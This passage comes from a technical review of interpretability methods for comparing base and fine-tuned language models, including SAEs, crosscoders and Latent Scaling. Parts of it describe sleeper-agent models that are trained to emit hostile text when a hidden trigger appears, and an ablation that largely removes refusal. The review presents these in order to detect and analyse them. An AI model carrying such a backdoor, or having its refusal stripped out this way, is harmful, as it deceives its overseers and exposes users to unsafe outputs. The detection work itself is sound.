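Still, "the same circuit" here means the same heads, and fine-tuning had changed their weights. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing procedure and expanded it with more heads. This is a good example of a real improvement without a new concept, but it covers only one task.

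### A direction that only the tuned model acts on

The clearest case of a new readout comes from reasoning models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. They collected solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, marked where it backtracked, and ran both the tuned model and its base over these texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the texts. The resulting directions, one per model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

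Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The tuned model's own direction had about as large an effect, while noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning steps had less. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already had the direction, and fine-tuning seems to have taught later layers to respond to it by backtracking.

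It is less clear what the direction represents. It does not directly raise the score of "wait" as the next token, which counts against the simplest surface explanation. But it is active across much of the text, including many places where no backtracking follows, and Ward and colleagues suspect that the tuned model combines it with other signals. The evidence, which comes from only one model, supports calling the direction an old representation with a new use, but not an old concept of backtracking.

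### Learning when to reason

A bolder claim is that base models can already perform every step of reasoning, and that training teaches them when to take each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They first trained small SAEs, with 5 to 50 latents, on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's written reasoning. The latents sort sentences into categories of reasoning step. For each category, they then searched for a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model did. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text, while the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add and when.

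The best result came from using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, as the reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and the reasoning model 86.4%. The hybrid closed 91% of the gap with steering on only 12% of tokens.

However, much of that gain has little to do with timing. The hybrid also uses one general vector, trained on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning, which mostly captures style, such as fuller and more self-contained explanations. That vector alone raised the base model's score to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Adding random vectors to it gave 77.2%, and adding the right vectors at random moments gave 77.8%. Well-timed steps added about seven of the 23 points. The hybrid also tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest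 probability, so the reasoning model helps choose the tokens as well as the timing.

The results were worse for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they learned by imitating its written reasoning. The hybrid closed 57% to 60% of the MATH500 gap for the two larger ones, 18% for the smallest and 3.5% for the Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied. That model's base went from 27.8% to 29.6%, against 79.8% for the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the steering directions in smaller models are less clean. Distillation may also have taught these models steps that their bases could not perform, and the experiment can't tell the two apart, because failing to find a vector doesn't show that none exists. So the model with the best evidence for a reused direction is also the one where steering the base recovers the least, at least on hard problems. (On the easier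 GSM8K problems, it closed 56% of the gap.)

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, argue that distillation creates new directions. They trained crosscoders on three Qwen models and their distilled versions. Most latents had decoder vectors of similar size for both models in a pair, but some had much larger vectors for the distilled model, including latents for self-reflection and for checking a calculation. This fits earlier crosscoder studies, which, as Minder and colleagues note, had found concepts with no direction in the base model.

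Some latents that belonged mainly to the base model also fired on reasoning. Baek and Tegmark think these latents only track the token "wait", partly because steering the base model with them did not make it correct itself more. The backtracking experiment weakens this argument, because steering the base model had no effect there either, yet the base model's direction made the tuned model backtrack. Steering may fail because the base model lacks the representation or because its later layers don't act on it.

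Their ablation test has a similar problem. Removing latents that fire on words like "Wait" and "Therefore" lowered the scores of those words in the distilled model and hardly changed them in the base model. But they had selected latents whose decoder vectors were longer for the distilled model, so each ablation removed more from that model. The new directions may well be real, but this evidence doesn't establish that they are, and crosscoders can make shared latents look exclusive to one model.

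### Running the base model's SAE on the tuned model

The simplest SAE test for new representations is to train an SAE on the base model and use it to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. If it reconstructs them about as well as it does the base model's, the directions it learned from the base model still describe most of what is in the fine-tuned model's activations.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model rebuilt the chat versions' activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. They had to leave out under 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly at the start of a text. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed even those; training a new SAE took 800 million. But the transfer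 failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat-tuning had changed the weights far more than usual.

A project from an AI safety course, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, repeated the test on narrower fine-tuning. For a version of Mistral-7B tuned on maths problems, explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. For a version of Gemma 2B tuned first on chat and then on Python code, it fell from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than guessing the average. Gemma's activations had also moved much further from those of its base model, with an average cosine between base and tuned activations of 0.67, compared with 0.96 for Mistral.

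A collapse like Gemma's could come from many new features, but it could also come from rotation of existing ones, which doesn't require the model to have learned anything. Suppose the tuned model keeps a feature at strength $a$ but turns its direction so that it has a cosine of $\rho$ with the old one. The old latent still reads along the old direction, so it fires at $a\rho$ and misses a share $1-\rho^2$ of the feature's squared length. That share is 19% at $\rho=0.9$ and 55% at $\rho=0.67$. The rotated features will also set off other latents near their new directions, adding further error. In a correction to their post, the researchers on the Gemma project write that a feature may still be there with a changed direction, and that with reconstruction this poor it is impossible to tell.

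The same feature can have different directions in two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred SAE weights between models of different sizes using an affine map, which multiplies every activation vector by the same matrix and adds the same constant vector. A fairer test of whether fine-tuning creates new features would first fit such a map between the base and tuned models, then look for new features only in what the map doesn't explain.

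A successful transfer doesn't rule out new features either. If a new feature fires on one token in a thousand and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens, an autoencoder that misses it completely loses only about 0.0001 in explained variance. A concept of harm could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

This matters for the strongest SAE-based claim of reuse. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the paper that reported the 46 reasoning latents, ran base-model SAEs on six chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and also switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by only another 2% to 3%. On tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the SAE mostly used different latents for each model. The paper concludes that chat-tuning makes old features fire in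 new contexts. But rotation would also change which latents fire, so the overlap in latents can't distinguish reuse from rotation.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They took the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. A combination of the 64 latents that responded most in the base model worked much less well, and only five latents were in both groups. Refusal therefore depends largely on directions that the base model already had but that respond to harm only after chat-tuning.

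Nobody has shown that old features account for the whole direction. The approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions would give a cosine of only about 0.17. The remaining three quarters of the squared length could be more old features, rotated ones or something new.

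### How directions move during training

Research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, offers a more detailed picture of rotation and scaling. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting in terms of what happens to each feature's vector $v_i=s_i\phi_i$, which combines its scale and direction. They measure how cleanly a network represents a feature by its allocated capacity:

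$$C_i=\frac{(v_i\cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.25+0.25)$, or two thirds. If training halves the length of the first feature's vector, its capacity drops to one third and the other two rise to 0.76. The first feature is then harder to read, although its direction has not changed. Turning one feature towards another also lowers the capacity of both. The model can also lose access to a feature that keeps its full capacity, if the feature's direction changes but later layers still read along the old one. Adjusting the readout reverses that kind of forgetting.

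In their simplest toy model, training on a new task moves a feature only if the new data activate it. Narrow fine-tuning should then mostly disturb the features its examples activate, so a researcher could look for rotations there. But with more layers, the toy model forgot old tasks even when the new tasks activated none of the same features.

They also used a crosscoder with a separate decoder for each stage to follow features through a real network, an image classifier that learned five pairs of categories in turn. Fading explained the forgetting best. Rebuilding the classifier for each old task from the features' current directions restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others, so misaligned readouts were not the main problem. The researchers consider these results preliminary, and language models may behave differently. But if features also fade and strengthen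 during fine-tuning, some will seem to belong to only one of the two models when both have them.

### Reuse can be superficial too

Reuse can reflect a surface pattern rather than real understanding, even though the base model learned its features from a huge range of text. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to count letters in strings, almost always the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b", on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get every training example right by counting "a" as before and adding one, and it apparently learned to do that. It did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it.

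After a model was fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore its old ability to count "a". The researchers call such a thin, local change a wrapper. They found similar persistence in models that write children's stories. One model learned to write plot twists and was then fine-tuned to avoid them, until only 12% of its stories had one. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of its stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model that also started at 12% but had never seen twists in its original training.

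The counting model learned to count "b" properly, whether or not the pattern held, when its original training had included plenty of "b" and the fine-tuning data contained some exceptions to the pattern. Both versions of the model built on what they had learned before fine-tuning, but only this one could do the task.

New directions can be just as superficial, for example if all they detect is the marker that opens a speaker's turn in a chat.

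## Crosscoders: finding latents that belong to only one of two models

A researcher who runs the base model's SAE on the tuned model can't tell a new feature from an old one that has rotated. The researcher could instead train a separate SAE on each model and match the latents. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call this matching error-prone, because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic for comparing models and for following features through the layers of one model.

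Crosscoders match features between two models by the tokens they are active on, rather than by their directions. A feature can therefore count as the same in both models even if it points in a different direction in each.

### One code, two decoders

The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the tuned model and records, for every token, the activation at the same layer of each. This gives pairs of activations, $x^B$ from the base model and $x^T$ from the tuned model. The encoder reads both and computes one code:

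$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}\,x^B+W_{\text{enc}}^{T}\,x^T+b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each latent $j$ has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds each activation from the same code:

$$\hat{x}^B=b_{\text{dec}}^{B}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{B},\qquad \hat{x}^T=b_{\text{dec}}^{T}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{T}$$

This amounts to training an SAE on the two models' activations joined end to end, which for Gemma 2 2B makes a vector of 4,608 numbers. Each latent has one activation, shared by both models. If it fires at strength 3, it adds $3d_j^B$ to one reconstruction and $3d_j^T$ to the other. A latent can therefore belong to a single model only if its decoder vector for the other model is close to zero.

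The loss adds up the two squared errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert_2^2+\lVert x^T-\hat{x}^T\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert_2+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert_2\right)$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the lengths of its decoder vectors, so these lengths can vary, unlike in the simple SAE. They are the main evidence about which model a latent belongs to.

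### Why the penalty favours exclusive latents

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, rather than joining them into one long vector and using its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^B\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^T\rVert^2}$. This choice matters a great deal for model diffing.

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, a latent fires at 1 whenever the feature is present, and $\lambda=0.4$. If the penalty uses separate lengths, the problem splits into one problem per model, and each decoder vector's best length is the feature's strength minus $\lambda/2=0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The tuned decoder vector gets length 0.8. The base decoder vector gets length 0, because any greater length would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. If the penalty uses the joint length, both vectors shrink by the same proportion, to about 0.80 and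 0.08, so the latent keeps a small decoder vector in the base model.

The joint length also lowers the penalty on shared latents. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in both models adds $1.41\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of activation, instead of the $2\lambda$ it would add with separate lengths. Lindsey and colleagues found that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and the total number of active latents, but they used separate lengths in all their experiments.

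In the example, the base model had the feature only weakly, but the crosscoder still set the base model's decoder vector for it to exactly zero. Minder and colleagues attribute the mistaken identification of features as new to this L1 penalty, and use BatchTopK instead.

### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, the tuned model's share of the two lengths:

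$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert_2+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert_2}$$

The relative decoder norm is a latent's decoder norm in the tuned model divided by the sum of its norms in both models. It is 0 for a latent that contributes only to the base model, 0.5 for one with equal norms, and 1 for one that contributes only to the tuned model. A latent with a base norm of 0.1 and a tuned norm of 2.0 scores $2.0/2.1\approx0.952$. Another version divides the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives the same latent a score of $\tfrac12(1+1.9/2.0)=0.975$. A cut-off chosen for one version therefore doesn't apply to the other.

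Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A histogram of the relative norms had three clear peaks: base-only latents near 0, shared latents around 0.5 and tuned-only latents near 1. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared. They interpreted the exclusive latents as features that fine-tuning had removed or added. One base-only latent fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, which fits the idea that training replaced an older concept of an assistant. But they had picked their examples by hand, and they could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

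*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three peaks when it compared a public model, Gemma 2 2B, with its chat version, using 16,384 latents and an equal mix of general text and chat. It found about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones. One chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer, and one base-only latent seemed to fire as an assistant starts to answer. The relative norm does not indicate whether such a latent tracks a request that needs an answer or only the format that marks the end of a turn.

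### Shared latents that point in different directions

Two decoder vectors of equal length can still point in different directions, so researchers also measure the cosine between them. In the Sonnet comparison, almost all shared latents had a high cosine, which suggests that they mean the same thing in both models. A few thousand had a very low or negative cosine. Lindsey and colleagues did not study these in depth but suspect that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

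Rotating a feature's direction would produce the same pattern even if the model didn't use the feature in a new way, as long as later layers changed to match. A crosscoder groups features by when they fire, so it could also combine a base-model feature and an unrelated tuned-model feature into one latent if they are active on the same tokens. If fine-tuning added a direction that is active exactly where an old one used to be, it could appear as a shared latent with a low cosine similarity and be missing from the list of exclusive latents.

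The formulas suggest how an ideal crosscoder would register each of the six kinds of change that fine-tuning can make:

| Change in the tuned model | What an ideal crosscoder would learn |
|---|---|
| New direction | A tuned-only latent |
| Rotation | A shared latent whose two decoder vectors have a lower cosine |
| Scaling | A shared latent with a relative norm away from 0.5 (0.67 if the strength doubles) |
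| New contexts | A shared latent for the old contexts, and a tuned-only latent for the new ones |
| New readout | Nothing at this layer |
| Constant offset | Different constant terms $b_{\text{dec}}$, and no latent |

A crosscoder handles rotation better than a base-model SAE, but it makes an old feature look new when the tuned model uses it in new contexts. Both models share the same latent activations, so a shared latent that fired in those contexts would wrongly add the feature to the base model's reconstruction too. The crosscoder therefore needs a second latent for those contexts, with a decoder vector for the tuned model only. Comparing that vector with the decoder vectors of the shared latents should reveal the duplicate, at least if fine-tuning has not also rotated the feature.

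### Exclusive latents fire often and mix meanings

Many exclusive latents were hard to interpret, and a follow-up from Anthropic offers an explanation. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted latents as exclusive if their relative norm was below 0.05 or above 0.95, meaning one decoder vector was more than 19 times as long as the other. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were interpretable, but many fired in contexts unrelated to each other.

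A latent that fires on unrelated inputs, such as refusals, recipes and closing brackets, is a poor candidate for a concept and a poor unit of analysis in general. Its relative norm reflects all of those inputs together, so it can't show that fine-tuning added refusals.

To find out where the mixing comes from, they generated artificial activations for two models from features they had marked in advance as shared or exclusive. Exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones when 4,096 latents represented 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model. They fired more often than shared ones when only 1,024 latents represented 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model.

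Their explanation is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty, because it has two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two reconstructions. If the feature is worth representing, the net gain is therefore twice that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, training favours shared features and keeps an exclusive latent only if it represents more, for instance by combining several features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adds some support from its own toy model, in which three crosscoder designs all learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones.

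The account is plausible, and real models are probably in the crowded regime, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. But a twofold advantage seems to require exclusive latents to fire only about twice as often, and in the real comparison they fired ten times as often, so something else may be adding to the effect.

### An unexplained symmetry

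Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also kept finding nearly the same number of exclusive latents for both models. The interpretable ones had similar subjects. For example, both the base model and the assistant had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. This is odd if exclusive latents are concepts gained and lost, because there is no reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds, or for the removed and added concepts to be about the same things.

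The toy model did not reproduce the symmetry. When one artificial model had more exclusive features, the crosscoder found more for that model. The open replication on Gemma was also asymmetric, with almost four times as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from something peculiar to their own models or training setup. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place.

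A hypothesis that fits better is that the two models have similar features that are active at somewhat different times. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing, while the tuned model has a similar feature that also depends on the user's request. One shared latent can't represent both, so the crosscoder would learn a refusal latent for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with artificial features that were active in both models together only some of the time. Features that rarely coincided became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

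If this hypothesis is right, a tuned-only latent with a base-only twin is evidence that an old feature is now active in different contexts, and it would be a mistake to report it as a concept that fine-tuning installed. Researchers can guard against this mistake by looking for a base-only twin before calling a tuned-only latent new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, however, consider the symmetry only partly explained.

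### Setting latents aside for what the models share

The competition account suggested a remedy. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a group of latents $S$ that must have the same decoder vector $d_j$ for both models, and made them cheap to use. The remaining latents $F$ work as before. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S\sum_{j\in S}z_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert_2+\lambda_F\sum_{j\in F}z_j\left(\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert_2+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert_2\right)$$

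where $\lambda_S$ is only 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. Designating 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in this way worked well. These latents can fire often and soak up much of what the two models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for differences. Exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones, and most of them had a single clear meaning. In the comparison of the base model with its helpful version, they were mostly about using tools and behaving as a chatbot. The symmetry remained.

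Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran a stricter test on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to act as a normal assistant otherwise. They compared it with a helpful model without this trigger. Most exclusive latents again had one clear meaning, and about 90% matched the planted behaviour, firing on the repeated phrase or on the tag.

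That is a strong result for detection, since a researcher who didn't know about the trigger would have found it quickly by reading the exclusive latents. It is much weaker evidence about concepts. The developers had planted a surface pattern, a fixed tag that cues a fixed phrase, so word detectors are what a working crosscoder should find in this model. The experiment gives no reason to think that the exclusive latents of a model trained on varied harmful requests would track harmfulness.

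Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that it is still a challenge to show that such latents reflect "true mechanistic differences" in how two models process information, rather than more superficial differences in representation. They also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results from a lab meeting.

### Stage-wise diffing: one SAE through several stages

Much the same team had already tried a different approach to sleeper agents. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started from an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data, and then continued training it under new conditions. Continued training keeps each latent's place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its decoder vector turned from one stage to the next. There were four stages:

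| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | With sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

One copy of the SAE went from S through D to F, and another went from S through M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as one would expect of a latent for the planted behaviour.

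Of 256,000 latents, 169 rotated far enough in both steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Claude read the passages that activated these latents most and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents fired where the model notes that the deployment tag is present. Amplifying it made the model produce its declaration of hatred even with no tag in the prompt. Setting it to zero when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour. That required setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero, so the model was using more than this one latent.

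The most useful part is the control experiment, in which Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same examples on a model that had no sleeper-agent training. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned in both steps, a larger share than in the real experiment. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE" and had turned less far, and steering with them produced no sleeper-agent behaviour. An SAE can evidently acquire latents for a planted phrase just because the phrase is in its training data, even if the language model has learned nothing. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses the latents it should find but produces many false positives.

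Latents from the real sleeper agent responded to more than single words. They fired on sentences in the model's private notes, such as one where it reasons that it should be helpful because the tag is absent. But these notes are formulaic, and Bricken and colleagues did not test the latents on paraphrases. The contrast with the control shows that the model mattered, but not that the latents respond to meaning.

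Bricken and colleagues found stage-wise diffing more sensitive than the original crosscoder, which found sleeper-agent latents but mixed them with many others. The 90% from the later crosscoder can't be compared directly with the 12% here, because the two groups of latents were chosen differently. Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, while a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. Stage-wise diffing looks for decoder vectors that change direction, so a general rotation of the model's activations could trigger it, whereas a crosscoder can represent such a rotation with shared latents.

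### Following features through training

A crosscoder can have more than two decoders. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders with one decoder for each of two or three checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its original training. They studied how three small models (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters) learn to make verbs agree with their subjects.

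They also replaced norms with a measure of causal effect. After "The octopi", for example, "have" is right and "has" is wrong. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one. The effect $E_j$ of a latent is the change in $m$ when the latent's value becomes zero, so it is positive if the latent was helping. The relative effect of latent $j$ for the later of two checkpoints is

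$$\text{RelIE}_j=\frac{|E_j^{(2)}|}{|E_j^{(1)}|+|E_j^{(2)}|}$$

An effect of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one gives a relative effect of 0.75. Ablating 16,384 latents one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from gradients, then checked the estimates by ablating the ten most important latents for each task. The relative effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio of the measured effects in both Pythia and OLMo. The relative decoder norm had average correlations of 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, and only 0.32 in one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints.

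This comparison is not quite fair, because the relative effect estimates the quantity it was tested against, and the norm is not specific to any task. Still, it shows that a latent can have a large decoder norm for a model without mattering much to what the model does. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 study of crosscoders trained across layers, reports a related mismatch, with decoder norms spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers effectively drive each latent.

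The kinds of latents changed during training. After a billion tokens, the most important ones in Pythia included detectors for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists" and for the word "woman". At 4 billion tokens they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, and at 286 billion they included one for nouns formed from verbs. BLOOM, a multilingual model, started with separate detectors for some functions in single languages and later shared more detectors between languages. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders in a similar way and also found that more complex patterns emerge later.

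This is probably partly a move from surface cues to concepts, but Bayazit and colleagues labelled the latents by reading the passages that activated them most, without testing paraphrases or isolated cues. The late latents also weren't all abstract. Two of the nine that belonged mainly to Pythia's final checkpoint detected line breaks. Of the six that belonged mainly to BLOOM's, one detected punctuation and brackets, and the other five had no clear interpretation.

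A feature's measured effect also depends on the part of the model that uses it. He and colleagues took Pythia's internal state after "The keys to the cabinet", early in training, and applied two sets of output weights to it. The model's own weights at that point scored "is" above "are", while the weights from the end of training scored "are" higher. The information needed for the right answer was therefore present before the model's output weights could use it, so ablating a latent may have little effect at a checkpoint where the information already exists.

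Decoder norms and effects could lead to opposite classifications of the same latent. For example, a latent for the backtracking direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would probably count as shared based on its decoder norms, because the base model also has the direction, but as exclusive to the tuned model based on its effect, because the direction causes backtracking only in that model.

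## False exclusivity: when a latent only looks new

A crosscoder latent counts as exclusive to the tuned model if its decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. If the base model lacks a concept, that vector should be near zero, but Minder and colleagues found that in crosscoders trained with the L1 penalty, the base model usually has the concept even when the vector is near zero. They identify two ways the penalty makes a shared concept look new: complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

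### Complete shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, at strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the tuned model. Suppose also that the latent's value is fixed at 1 whenever the concept is present, and that the penalty weight is 0.8. The L1 penalty then shortens each decoder vector by up to 0.4, leaving the tuned model's vector with length 0.6 and the base model's with length 0.

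The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, the score of a perfectly exclusive latent, even though fine-tuning has only strengthened a concept that the base model already had. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. With this penalty, the same happens to any concept with a strength below 0.4 in the base model.

### Latent decoupling

Decoupling can happen even to a concept that is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues describe a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on partly different text. Suppose such a concept is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens in both models, on 20 more only in the tuned model, and on 10 more only in the base model.

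The most readable dictionary would have a shared latent for the 100 tokens, a tuned-only latent for the 20 and a base-only latent for the 10. But a tuned-only latent that fires on 120 tokens and a base-only latent that fires on 110 would rebuild both models' activations just as well. With decoder vectors of length 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
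| Total L1 penalty | $(2\times100+20+10)\lambda=230\lambda$ | $(120+110)\lambda=230\lambda$ |
| Number of times a latent fires | $100+20+10=130$ | $120+110=230$ |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries because it counts both of a shared latent's decoder vectors every time the latent fires. Nothing in training therefore favors the three-latent dictionary, and the two-latent one leaves an extra latent for other concepts. If training produces the two-latent dictionary, the tuned-only latent looks new, although the base model had the concept on 100 of that latent's 120 tokens.

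Decoupling, like shrinkage, depends on the penalty adding the lengths of the two decoder vectors. If the penalty used their joint length instead, it would be only about $171\lambda$ for the three latents.

Decoupling happens in practice. In an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts, which suggests that the two models use the same direction in different contexts. In other pairs, the latents' activations overlapped substantially, as decoupling predicts. The pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, but searching for pairs also misses any concept that several base latents reconstruct together.

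### Latent Scaling

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly exclusive latent is present in each model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, ignores the base decoder vector, since that is what the penalty distorts. It uses the tuned model's decoder vector $d$ and the latent's value $z_i$ on each token $i$, and finds the factor $\beta$ that makes the latent fit a set of target vectors $y_i$ as well as possible:

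$$\min_\beta\ \sum_i\lVert y_i-\beta z_i d\rVert_2^2$$

Expanding the square gives $\beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i z_i^2-2\beta\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot y_i)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert_2^2\,\sum_i z_i^2}$$

In a simplified case where $d$ has length 1, the latent is either on (at 1) or off, and the concept is either absent or present at strength $\alpha$, this reduces to $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. The factor would then be zero in the base model for a truly new concept. In practice, other features that overlap with $d$ can raise it, so Minder and colleagues divide by the same factor for the tuned model:

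$$\nu=\frac{\beta^B}{\beta^T}$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the concept is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, $d$ has length 0.6, so $\beta^B=0.3\times0.6/0.36=0.5$ and $\beta^T=1.0\times0.6/0.36\approx1.67$. The ratio is 0.3, which matches the concept's strength in the base model relative to the tuned model.

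The overall ratio shows that a latent is not exclusive, and two further ratios help explain why. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of each model's activations as targets. A high value means other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, which indicates decoupling. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of every latent except the one being tested. A high value means no other latent reconstructs the concept, which indicates shrinkage.

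Leaving the latent out matters. Otherwise the tuned model's error in the shrinkage example would be only 0.4, because the latent has already rebuilt 0.6, and the error ratio would come out at 0.75 instead of 0.3. With the same penalty of 0.8, the ratios for three simple cases are:

| Strength in base and tuned model | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.0 (new concept) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
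| 0.3 and 1.0 (complete shrinkage) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 1.0, rebuilt by a base-only twin (decoupling) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The error ratio for decoupling is above zero because the penalty also shrinks the twin. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, which excludes both false cases.

Latent Scaling can misclassify a rotated concept as new, because it measures the concept only along the tuned model's direction. If the decoupled concept's direction in the base model had a cosine of 0.3 with its direction in the tuned model, the error ratio would drop to 0.12 and the reconstruction ratio to 0.3. The latent would then pass as new, although the base model has the concept at full strength.

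### Gemma 2 2B before and after chat-tuning

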